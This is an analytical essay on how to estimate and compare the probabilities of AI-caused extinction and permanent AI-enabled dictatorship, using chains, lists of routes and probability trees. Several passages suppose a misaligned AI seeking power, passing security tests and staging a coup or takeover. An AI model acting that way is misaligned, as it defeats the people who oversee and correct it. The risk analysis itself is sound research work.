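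Natural disasters threaten such a regime less than they threaten humanity. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, while the regime's AI systems need only electricity, which they could get from nuclear power. Ord estimates that the natural existential risk to humanity is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Even if the regime faced the same risk, it would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

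Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less certain about aligning AGI and keeping it aligned, because they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up economic growth and technological progress. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Aliens, the exhaustion of usable resources and upheavals in the universe could end any regime, so the standard of a 1% chance of ever ending has to exclude these causes.

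Their argument depends on a large condition, that people can align AGI. They expect this to be easier for a dominant regime than for competing companies. The regime would need only human-level systems, could accept slow and expensive methods, and could ban any AI it didn't trust. But it has to become dominant first. If developers deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is rule by misaligned AI, which would be an AI takeover rather than lock-in.

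Their claims are also about what is feasible, not what is likely. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its own founders could never change. A dictator could avoid this problem by keeping the power to change the goals during his lifetime and fixing them only after his death. Some rulers have wanted lasting influence. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of other gods and put up monuments with names that described them as permanent, but after his death the old religion returned and later Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

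A regime could also become permanent gradually. It might first invest enough to survive a few decades, then use those decades to make itself secure for centuries. A forecast that stops in 2070 could miss such a case, because a world dictatorship founded in 2065 might not yet meet the 1% standard. It makes sense to record the probability of these unfinished cases separately, along with the chance that they would later become permanent.

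### From one country to most of the world

*AGI and Lock-in* starts from a regime that is already dominant, so a forecaster has to estimate separately how likely any regime is to reach that position. According to 80,000 Hours, a regime could do so by using force or threats, or by taking over an institution that already has great power, such as a future world government.

There have been almost no open attempts to conquer large territories in the past fifty years, but 80,000 Hours doesn't take much comfort from this, given Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also cites the Gulf War, in which American superiority in precision weapons and computing was overwhelming. That war is weak evidence about world conquest because Iraq was far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. A regime that wanted to rule the other great powers would have to disable their nuclear forces or convince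 their leaders that resistance was hopeless.

A state might turn a lead in one technology into control over other states. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, but rivals might fight back, for instance by jamming. Control of space would be a great military advantage, but a regime that had it would still have to impose its rule on billions of people on the ground.

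Global rule might come about through agreement rather than conquest. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states with different values could design AI systems to represent a compromise between them and give those systems the military power to enforce it. They propose this as a general way to make lasting commitments, but dictators could use it too. Since autocracies already contain nearly three quarters of the world's people, a pact among some of the largest could cover more than half of humanity. It would count as lock-in if the rulers governed as a group and their AI made the arrangement permanent, but not if they remained separate autocracies that could still turn on one another.

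Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that by 2070 someone has unchecked control of a state with leading AI, a 5% chance that such a regime then becomes global, and a 40% chance that a global regime becomes permanent. The probability of lock-in is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.6%. The last factor can be as high as 40% only because the regime is already global. A regime that ruled one country and had well-armed rivals would be much less likely to last forever.

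### The 80,000 Hours calculation

The 0.3% estimate by 80,000 Hours has three links:

| Link | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime | 25% | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to use it for that purpose | 25% | 6.3% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% | 0.3% |

This is a chain estimate, like Carlsmith's. The three-factor formula for lock-in is also one, even when its first factor comes from a list of pathways.

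Anyone who expects AGI this century and accepts the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* will think 25% is low for technical possibility. Raising it to 70% and leaving the other links unchanged gives 0.9%. The 25% for an attempt may also be low, because many rulers could have the opportunity within a century and only one has to try. Raising that to 50% as well gives a total of 1.8%.

The 5% accounts for most of the scepticism, and it combines two obstacles. Somebody has to become dominant, and the resulting regime has to last. A forecaster who thinks dominance is very unlikely but permanence easy afterwards would reach a similar number to one who thinks the reverse. But if one state gained a huge lead in AI, the first forecaster would have to raise the 5% a great deal and the second only a little.

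Stephen Clare also multiplied three probabilities to reach his much lower figure of 1 in 30,000. He gave a 10% chance that somebody invents AI that provides a decisive advantage over rivals, a 3% chance that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state makes its rule permanent. The two results differ by a factor of about a hundred, although no step differs from its closest counterpart by a factor of more than about eight. The steps don't match exactly, and Clare's estimate covers a narrower event, but the example shows how quickly modest differences multiply.

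### Dice rolls and a black hole

Reistad's draft gives a much more pessimistic view of tyranny. The surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted security that it lists as requirements would protect a ruler against revolt and splits in the elite. They would do less about foreign rivals, who can build autonomous weapons too, and little about succession. AI much weaker than a superintelligence may therefore be enough for a long tyranny in one country but not for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues leave room for Reistad's view because they find it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas could support extreme stability, but a regime would still need to have no rival strong enough to overthrow it.

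The draft's "dice rolls" argument is that many regimes each have a chance to entrench themselves. Reistad counts about 15. If each has an independent 2% chance:

P(at least one entrenched) = 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

The answer depends heavily on which regimes are counted. Counting V-Dem's 35 closed autocracies would give 51%, and counting all 92 autocracies would give 84%. The regimes' chances aren't independent, because they all depend on the same technology. If the technology has only a 25% chance of existing, as 80,000 Hours estimates, each regime's 2% chance becomes 8% in the futures where it exists. The chance that at least one regime entrenches itself is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.92¹⁵), or about 18%.

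More importantly, neither 26% nor 18% is the probability of world rule. A small dictatorship might buy or steal enough AI to control its own population forever and still be unable to govern its neighbours. If each entrenched regime had a 5% chance of ruling most of humanity, the probability of a global regime would be 15 × 2% × 5%, or 1.5%. The 15 chances can be added because only one regime can rule most of humanity. Entrenched regimes would also obstruct one another, so having more of them might make each less likely to rule the world.

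Reistad also compares stable totalitarianism to a black hole, which the world can fall into but never leave. If the chance of falling in is 1% each century, the chance of it happening within 100 centuries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *AGI and Lock-in* contains a more general version of this argument, that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will very probably end up in one. But Finnveden and colleagues conclude only that some features of society will eventually become stable. Democratic government could be one of those features, in which case the world would never become totalitarian.

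The 63% also depends on there being no way out. Suppose the world has a 1% chance per century of entering a global tyranny and a 10% chance per century of leaving one. In the long run, entries and exits balance, so if s is the share of time the world spends under tyranny:

1% × (1 − s) = 10% × s

This gives s = 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A 10% chance of escape per century is roughly 0.1% a year, so these tyrannies would still be far more durable than North Korea's has been. The black hole argument therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can ever escape. That is what *AGI and Lock-in* argues for, so the black hole argument cannot be evidence that lock-in is possible.

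The argument is also persuasive mostly because it covers ten thousand years. A risk of 1% per century amounts to only about 0.4% between late 2026 and the end of 2070.

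## Checking whether the form of an estimate drives its size

Reistad's dice rolls gave a 26% chance that at least one regime entrenches itself, while 80,000 Hours' chain gave a 0.3% chance of a regime that dominates much of the world. Most of that gap exists because the two events are different, but some of it could come from the arithmetic, since Reistad combined many chances of success and 80,000 Hours multiplied several steps. The arithmetic could also affect any other comparison that uses a chain for extinction and a list of pathways for authoritarian rule. Both methods give the right answer if the forecaster puts in the right numbers, but people tend to choose numbers that make a chain come out too low and a detailed list too high. A forecaster who uses a different form for each risk therefore needs to check how much the forms affect the estimates.

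### Two forms of the same calculation

Each entry on a list of pathways is the product of a chain of probabilities. For example, "company executive, 2%" might stand for a 40% chance that an executive gets AI that obeys him alone, a 25% chance that he then uses it to build an armed force, and a 20% chance that this force defeats the state's. Similarly, Carlsmith's six premises together make up one entry on a list of ways power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. The percentage point or two that he would add for cases outside the premises is a second entry.

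If the forecaster sorts the routes so that no future belongs to two of them, both forms fit into one formula:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + P(route 3) + …

P(each route) = P(first step) × P(second step | first) × P(third step | first and second) × …

A catastrophe that requires several steps won't happen if any of them fails, so an argument about its probability can be rewritten as a list of ways to avoid it. Carlsmith did this in an appendix. In the version with three premises, humanity avoids the catastrophe if nobody can build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070 (35%), if people can build it but alignment isn't especially hard (65% × 65%, or about 42%), or if people can build it and alignment is hard but AI still doesn't disempower humanity (65% × 35% × 80%, or about 18%). These add up to about 95%, which leaves the same 5% for catastrophe.

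Davidson and his co-authors set out a parallel between the two risks when they announced their report on coups:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

They think that most of the detailed scenarios in one column also fit the other. For example, a misaligned AI could pass the same security tests as the secretly loyal robots that Forethought describes, and carry out the same coup for itself. It could also build its own armed force. It might gain political influence until nobody could overrule it, instead of winning an election and dismantling the checks on its power.

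The risks are easier to compare when their steps are written in parallel columns. If both risks require superhuman AI, the first step has the same probability in each column and cannot affect the ranking. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% and 30% to the last two steps of takeover, and 30% and 10% to the last two steps of a coup. The products are 6% and 3%, so takeover is twice as likely as a coup, however likely superhuman AI is. Reistad would object that a tyrant needs only weaker AI. Someone who agrees should give the coup column a different first step.

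The parallel stops before either extinction or lock-in, so the forecaster still has to add one step to the first column and two to the second, even though this makes the chains unequal in length.

### Why chains tend to come out low

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts that he had described "six stages of doom" that Trump would face over the coming months. Silver assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 2%, for surviving all six. By early January he had raised the estimate to 12% or 13% (Morris 2016), and in May Trump beat his last rivals.

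Yudkowsky used this forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He said this happens because people don't adjust their estimates enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened, avoid giving any stage a probability close to 100%, and forget that the event could happen without passing through every stage.

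The first mistake could have accounted for most of Silver's error. Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump's support is shallow and a 20% chance that it is solid. If it is shallow, Trump has a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and if it is solid, he has a 90% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's number. But each survival is evidence that the support is solid, so his chances at the next five stages rise to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Multiplying all six gives him about an 11% chance of surviving every stage. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a later passage in which Silver wrote that 10% or 15% would have been an appropriate forecast.

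Even so, Trump's nomination is weak evidence against chains in general. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Silver explained his mistake differently. According to The Advocate, he said that his site's early odds for Trump, unlike almost all its other forecasts, were educated guesses not based on a statistical model. The poll analyst Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed, and thought the data had pointed clearly towards Trump for a long time. Someone who ignored the data and guessed a single number might have been just as wrong.

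*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) looks for the problem in the probabilities that several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for his six premises. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise tended to give a higher probability to the other as well. The post suggests that the same general beliefs influence several of the numbers. For example, somebody who expects sudden jumps in technology may think both that alignment will be hard and that misaligned AI will be able to take over. If the early premises turned out to be true, a sceptic would therefore have reason to doubt the beliefs behind all the later numbers.

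The post also says that readers should put almost no trust in this statistic, which is fair, because the 15 correlations aren't independent and differences between reviewers don't show that any single reviewer failed to adjust. But its argument doesn't depend on the statistic. An investor who loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against Boeing on Thursday, even if he had separate reasons for each bet, because other investors may know something he doesn't. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that AI takeover is unlikely, and then has to imagine that the first three premises have come true, should give more weight to the views of people who predicted them.

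Avoiding high probabilities can distort an estimate as much as failing to adjust. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 95%, the chance that all ten happen is 60%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 85% each time gets 20%. For this reason, Carlsmith warned that a result might depend too much on the number of premises, and he also wrote his argument with three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for his six premises. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he had tried to make the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

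*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports a more independent test. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about Carlsmith's six premises and the probability that all six were true. Their median probabilities for the premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. But their overall probability was 1%, about five times as high.

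Multiplying medians can produce a gap like this one without anybody making a mistake, so the gap doesn't prove that multiplication made each superforecaster's estimate five times too low. For example, three people might estimate two steps, with one giving 80% and 20%, another 20% and 80%, and the third 30% and 30%. The median for each step is 30%, so the medians multiply to 9%, but the median of the three people's own products is 16%. A better test is to ask each person for both their product and a direct estimate of the same event. The survey asked forecasters whether the two differed significantly, and in which direction.

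### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's chain

Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of making all three mistakes that Yudkowsky described, although the blogger knew about the fallacy. One complaint concerned the blogger's two 70% figures for alignment, which together imply a 91% chance of success. Harms thought many of the blogger's arguments for better methods also applied to ordinary training, so they should have lost their force once ordinary training had failed.

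The blogger could test this by estimating the probability that alignment succeeds by any method, without splitting it in two. If he said 91%, the split would have made no difference. If he said 75%, his chain would give a 7.2% probability of catastrophe instead of 2.6%, with his other numbers unchanged.

Harms also showed that staged estimates can exaggerate danger, because the multiple-stage fallacy applies to survival too. A forecaster might argue that humanity has to survive superhuman AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. The forecaster knows nothing special about a year such as 2093, and a 99% chance of surviving each year sounds generous. But that gives only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years, and so a 63% chance of catastrophe.

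But Harms used the same technique. The blogger had given a 60% chance that people would catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and ban it. Harms replied that the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to act together, they have to win, and then they have to keep the ban in place more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Replacing the blogger's 60% with 33% raises the probability of catastrophe in his chain to about 4.4%. Harms may be right that 60% was too high, but dividing a hopeful outcome into five requirements has the same weakness he criticised in the blogger's chain. A successful shutdown might not need all five to go right separately, since people who had noticed a frightening AI would probably be much more willing to act together.

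### When an event really does need many steps

Multiplying probabilities can be a valid way to make an estimate, since some events depend on many conditions, as Carlsmith pointed out. He also noted that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. An estimate with few premises can leave some of the necessary conditions unstated.

Lock-in is especially easy to misjudge with a direct guess. A forecaster who is asked for the chance of a permanent AI dictatorship may picture a president with an army of robots and say 5%. That scenario covers only the seizure of one country. Breaking the estimate into a chain of steps makes the forecaster also consider whether the regime would spread and last.

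Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was a calculation by Kaufman about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman rejected the suggestion that he was a sceptic who had simply added stages until the answer was low. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up before he built his model. He admitted that the first version needed more work, but still thought that going through the steps was useful when people had little else to go on. It also helps them avoid the planning fallacy, which is expecting plans to go more smoothly than they will.

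Kaufman could have made the first two mistakes Yudkowsky describes without wanting a low answer, so his good intentions don't show that his numbers were right. But two examples chosen because someone thought they had gone wrong can't show how often chains mislead. *Multiple stages of fallacy* also notes a lack of good evidence that chains usually give low answers in practice. The fallacy is therefore a reason for a forecaster to check a chain, but not to assume that the true probability is higher.

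### Why lists tend to come out high

Psychologists have better experimental evidence about lists. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start, using a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw it estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch, and they put about 8 in the seventh.

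A second group saw a shorter tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". The first group had attributed 47 failures out of a hundred to those causes and the original "other" branch combined. If the shorter tree had made no difference, the second group would have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put about 14. A third group saw a tree that left out the other three named branches, and put about 23 there when the first group's answers implied 61. Experienced car mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

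People attributed more of the failures to a branch when the experimenters divided it into two. Adding detail to the branches without dividing them had little effect. The number of separate entries for a cause therefore seems to matter more than the amount of detail in its description.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory*. They argued that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that different descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. They called this evidence the description's support, written s. When somebody compares description A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

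P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers exactly the same cases as two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory says that mentioning them separately can only increase the support or leave it unchanged:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Mentioning cases separately can remind people of ones they had forgotten or make known ones more vivid. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When the students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73% for the same event.

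The higher answer was closer to the truth, since natural causes account for over 90% of American deaths. Listing the cases can correct a serious omission, so a higher total isn't always worse. But people avoid giving very low probabilities, just as they avoid very high ones, and this can inflate the total when a list has many entries. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. A forecaster who feels that 2% is the lowest reasonable number, and assigns it to each route, gets about 18%.

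Support theory suggests why chains and lists may err in opposite directions. A list of pathways splits the bad outcome into separate parts, while a chain splits up the ways to avoid it, one for each step that could fail. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a support of 1 and safety a support of 9, the judged probability of catastrophe is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Listing the routes to catastrophe might raise its support to 2, which would make the probability 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. Listing the ways to stay safe might instead raise the support for safety to 16, which would make the probability of catastrophe 1 ÷ 17, or 6%. Tversky and Koehler didn't test forecasts about AI, and a chain requires several judgements rather than one, so the sizes of these effects are only illustrative.

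A forecaster who writes a chain for extinction and a detailed list for authoritarian rule should therefore expect the method to make authoritarian rule look more likely by comparison. The bias in published figures could go either way. 80,000 Hours and Stephen Clare used chains to estimate lock-in, which may have made their numbers too low. Forethought's list would also give too low a total if its readers put nothing under "other routes", because they would underestimate the unlisted routes, as the people who saw the shortened fault trees did.

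### Writing each risk in both forms

The remedy is to estimate both risks in both forms and compare the results:

1. Make a direct guess for each outcome before breaking either of them down, and write it down so that it can't change later.
2. Write a chain for each outcome. Divide the parts that the two risks share in the same way, and give the other parts a similar level of detail.
3. Write a list of routes for each outcome, with about the same number of entries on both lists and an entry for other routes. Sort the futures so that none belongs to two entries.
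4. Choose the numbers for the second form without looking at the first, preferably after a few days. If several people are taking part, ask each of them for both forms.
5. Divide the higher result for each outcome by the lower one. Use this ratio as a rough measure of how much the form matters.
6. Turn each entry on the list back into a chain to find out which numbers disagree, and revise them until both forms give the same total.

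The ratio can be large for a good reason, such as when the list includes a real route that the chain omits. The forecaster should then add that route to the chain. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that either figure is right, because the same mistaken belief about AI could affect both.

Suppose a forecaster has written the invented chain from the previous section, which gave lock-in a probability of 0.6% (30% for control of a state with leading AI, 5% for global rule and 40% for permanence). A week later, the same forecaster estimates lock-in by listing the routes:

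| Route to lock-in | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An existing autocracy subdues its rivals | 0.8% | 0.48% |
| A new ruler of a democratic power does so | 0.7% | 0.24% |
| Several autocrats make a pact that AI enforces | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Someone captures a world government | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Other routes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The first total is about four times the result of the chain, partly because of the second entry. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new ruler of a democratic power will control leading AI, and a 40% chance that a global regime would become permanent. For this route to have a probability of 0.7%, such a ruler would need a 17.5% chance of subduing the rest of the world (0.7% ÷ 10% ÷ 40%). In the chain, the forecaster had given any such regime only a 5% chance of becoming global. On reflection, the forecaster settles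 on 6% and also applies it to the existing autocracies, which have a 20% chance of controlling leading AI.

The chain was also wrong, because the forecaster had thought only of conquest and threats when choosing the 5%, and had forgotten pacts and world governments. These routes deserve some probability, though less than they first received. After the changes, the probability of lock-in is 1.1%, nearly twice the first chain's result and less than half the first list's.

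To find out whether the form affects the ranking, the forecaster needs both figures for extinction too. Suppose the chain gives 1.4%, as Carlsmith's probability of takeover and Redwood Research's probability of death do when multiplied, and a list of routes gives 3.5%. The unrevised estimates are then:

| Outcome | Chain | List of routes |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Lock-in | 0.6% | 2.5% |

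The estimate for extinction is higher than the estimate for lock-in if the forecaster compares the two chains or the two lists. But a forecaster who used a chain for extinction and a list for lock-in, as is usual, would compare 1.4% with 2.5% and conclude that lock-in was nearly twice as likely.

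## Putting both outcomes in one probability tree

A forecaster's estimates for extinction and lock-in can contradict each other even when they are written in the same form. The forecaster might assume a 50% chance that superhuman AI is misaligned when estimating extinction, but a 90% chance that it obeys its owner when estimating lock-in. These chances add up to 140%, which is impossible if misaligned AI and obedient AI are alternatives. Using one tree for both outcomes prevents this mistake, because the probabilities of the branches at each split must sum to 100%.

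### An earlier tree of AI catastrophes

One entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk sorted all AI catastrophes into a single tree. The entrants estimated a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe because humans lose control of AI, and a 6.0% chance of an existential catastrophe that AI causes or worsens in other ways. Both estimates are conditional on developers building AGI by 2070.

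The entrants started with the total chance of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to AI. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. The entrants divided this by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, which they took from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and got a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

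They split this 26% by asking four questions. The probabilities are all conditional on an AI catastrophe having happened, and the later ones are also conditional on the earlier answers.

| Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Do AI companies or states try to win at all costs? | 60% |
| Does AI advance very quickly once it reaches human level? | 50% if competition is intense, 30% if it is mild |
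| Does one superintelligent system dominate? | Between 30% and 75% |
| Is the AI misaligned? | Between 50% and 80% |

Four yes-or-no questions produce 16 branches. The branch with four "yes" answers, for instance, accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 12.6%, of all AI catastrophes. For each branch, the entrants estimated how many of the catastrophes would come from losing control, and how many would be unrecoverable. Adding up the branches gave these results, which don't sum exactly because of rounding:

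| | Humans lose control of AI | Other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Loss of control is the less common kind of catastrophe here, but humanity fails to recover from nearly two thirds of those cases, compared with just over a third of the others. Changing the 26% total would scale the 5.7% and 6.0% figures by the same factor, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

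The entrants were thinking mainly of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and recommended that Open Philanthropy fund work against both, so their 6.0% should not be read as a probability of lock-in. They listed stable totalitarianism among other catastrophes but did not estimate its probability separately. They also counted a dystopia as unrecoverable if it had less than a 50% chance of ending within a thousand years, which is a much lower standard than a 1% chance of ever ending.

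The 26% is a poor starting point for estimating lock-in because it comes from questions about mass death. A dictator or a misaligned AI could take over the world without killing a tenth of its people. The entrants also used a single number for each input, and warned that a proper analysis of uncertainty might change their conclusions.

### A tree for extinction and lock-in

Lock-in needs branches of its own. The numbers in the following tree are purely illustrative, and the horizon is the end of 2070.

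- There is an 80% chance that developers build superhuman AI, and a 30% chance that it is misaligned if they do. Misaligned AI has a 40% chance of taking over, and a takeover has a 50% chance of leading to extinction.
- The other 70% of the time, superhuman AI is obedient. There is then a 25% chance that a small group controls it and tries to seize power, a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds, a 40% chance that the resulting regime becomes global, and a 50% chance that a global regime becomes permanent.
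- There is a 20% chance that nobody builds superhuman AI. Somebody then seizes power using weaker AI with a probability of 5%, the regime becomes global with a probability of 10%, and a global regime becomes permanent with a probability of 20%.

The forecaster multiplies along each branch and adds the two branches that lead to lock-in:

P(extinction) = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.8%

P(lock-in) = (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 1.1%

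Every future now has a place:

| How the future turns out | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, then extinction | 4.8% |
| AI takeover that some humans survive | 4.8% |
| Lock-in | 1.1% |
| Global authoritarian rule that isn't permanent | 1.2% |
| Seizure of power that doesn't become global | 4.3% |
| None of these | 83.8% |

The first two rows give AI takeover a probability of 9.6%, and the next three give a seizure of power 6.6%. On these estimates, AI takeover is about one and a half times as likely as a seizure of power, but extinction is about four times as likely as lock-in, because half of the takeovers lead to extinction and only about a sixth of the seizures lead to lock-in. Comparing extinction with a seizure of power, instead of with lock-in, reverses the ranking, since a seizure of power is more likely than extinction.

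More pessimistic assumptions about human power can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the chance of a small group controlling obedient AI and trying to seize power is 50%, a successful regime has an 80% chance of becoming global, and a global regime has a 90% chance of becoming permanent. The probability of lock-in then rises to 8.1%, above the 4.8% for extinction. Making only two of these changes leaves lock-in at 4.5% or less, so somebody who thinks AI makes permanence almost certain, but doubts one state could subdue the others, should still rank extinction higher in this tree.

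Lowering the chance of misalignment makes extinction less likely but lock-in more likely, because more futures then contain obedient AI that somebody could use to seize power. With the other original numbers unchanged, the two outcomes are equally likely when the chance of misalignment is about 9%. Two people who agree about everything else in the tree could still rank the risks differently because one is more optimistic about alignment.

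This fork is also the tree's biggest simplification. Companies will probably build many AI systems, and some might be misaligned while others obey their owners. In 14.4% of futures, the AI is misaligned but doesn't take over, and the tree has no branch for somebody later using better AI to establish a permanent dictatorship. If lock-in had the same 2% chance in those futures as in the ones with obedient AI, its total probability would rise to about 1.4%. That wouldn't change the ranking, but a forecaster who expects many competing systems should add branches for futures with both kinds of AI.

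Reistad would probably object to the 20% branch, because it treats tyranny based on weaker AI as unlikely. But even if a seizure of power had a 30% chance in that branch, with a 30% chance of becoming global and a 50% chance of becoming permanent, the probability of lock-in would rise only to 2.0%. A better version of this objection is that the tree leaves out futures in which a dictator takes over the world with weaker AI before developers build superhuman AI.

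### When one outcome prevents the other

Extinction and lock-in are competing risks. Extinction would make later authoritarian rule impossible, and a regime's rule would be permanent only if it prevented a later takeover by misaligned AI. The tree has no dates, so it doesn't show how much the order of the two dangers matters.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 0.25% chance of lock-in. The chance of getting through 50 years without either is:

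P(neither) = (0.995 × 0.9975)⁵⁰ ≈ 68.7%

The remaining 31.3% divides into 20.9% for extinction and 10.4% for lock-in, roughly in proportion to the yearly rates. If the risk of extinction disappeared and nothing else changed, the probability of lock-in would be:

P(lock-in without the risk of extinction) = 1 − 0.9975⁵⁰ ≈ 11.8%

Removing the risk of extinction makes lock-in more likely, but only because some futures that would have ended in extinction now last long enough for lock-in to occur. The combined risk therefore falls from 31.3% to 11.8%, a drop of 19.5 percentage points, which is slightly less than the 20.9 points of extinction risk removed. Removing the risk of lock-in instead would raise the probability of extinction from 20.9% to 22.2%.

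This effect is small when both risks are small. With yearly rates of 0.1% for extinction and 0.025% for lock-in, which give totals close to those in the tree, removing the risk of extinction raises the probability of lock-in only from 1.21% to 1.24%. In the tree itself, making all superhuman AI obedient would raise lock-in more, from 1.1% to 1.6%. This increase has nothing to do with timing and occurs because the technology that prevents extinction also helps to cause lock-in. A forecaster should keep the two effects separate, because competition between the risks follows from arithmetic, while the other effect depends on what people do with obedient AI.

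We can use the same model to test the claim that tyranny might arrive first. Suppose lock-in is possible from the start, at 0.25% a year, but extinction only becomes possible after ten years, at 0.5% a year. Over the 50 years, extinction has a probability of 16.9% and lock-in 10.9%. The head start narrows the gap, mainly by leaving fewer years in which extinction could happen, but lock-in would need a head start of about 24 years to become the more likely outcome. An outcome that becomes possible earlier isn't necessarily more probable, so an argument from the order of events also needs an estimate of how likely lock-in is in each of the early years.

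A constant yearly rate is a crude assumption, especially if Davidson is right that the danger will last only a limited time. The forecaster can allow for this by adding a third outcome, a lasting state in which neither extinction nor lock-in is likely. If the world has a 5% chance of reaching that state each year, and extinction is again possible from the start, the probabilities over 50 years fall sharply, to 8.3% for extinction and 4.1% for lock-in, but extinction is still twice as likely. People who disagree about how long the danger will last may therefore still agree about which outcome is more likely, as long as the world becomes safe from both risks at the same time.

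### Ranges instead of single numbers

All these calculations use exact inputs, although no forecaster knows whether the chance of misalignment is 30% or 15%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, studied what happens to a chain like Carlsmith's when its inputs are uncertain. The essay was an entry to an earlier contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, assuming somebody builds AGI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

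More than half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The results are lopsided because a single low answer can make the whole product small, and no answer can exceed 100% to make up for it. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that finding out whether we do would be more useful than refining the average.

Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% depends on an unusual average, the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by multiplying n odds together and taking the nth root. The ordinary average of the same products is about 9.6%. If there is an even chance that the risk is 0.1% or 30%, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 15%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2%. Somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 15%, because most of the catastrophes happen in the high-risk futures.

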